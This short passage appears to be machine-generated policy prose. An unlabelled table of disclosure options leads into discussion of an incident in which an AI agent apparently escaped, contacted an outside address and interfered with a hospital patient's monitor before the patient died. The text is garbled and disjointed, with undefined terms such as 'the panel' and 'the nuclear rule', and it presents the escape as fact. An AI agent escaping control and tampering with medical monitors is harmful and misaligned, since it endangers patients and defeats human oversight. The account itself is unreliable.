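| Yearly counts | Nothing | One escape and one death, or a range | Up to a year |
| Records that open on a date | Possibly the full story | What the agent did to the patient's monitor | 25 years or more now; five if adapted |
| Cleared panel | No such panel exists | Nothing, though the accident would be less likely | Before the test |

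Only a call within hours could have protected the patient who died. Nurses could then have disconnected the monitors from the network and sat with the sickest patients, or sent them to another hospital. But someone would first have had to notice the escape. The panel tells patients nothing, but it could have insisted on an alarm that went off when the agent reached an outside address.

Unlike an anonymous warning, the nuclear rule would let the patients know whom to hold responsible, but it would also expose the program. Officials would probably accept it only where the public had already heard of the program, or where an anonymous warning had failed and the hospital was still at risk. In other cases, the family would receive a payment within months and an explanation after five years.
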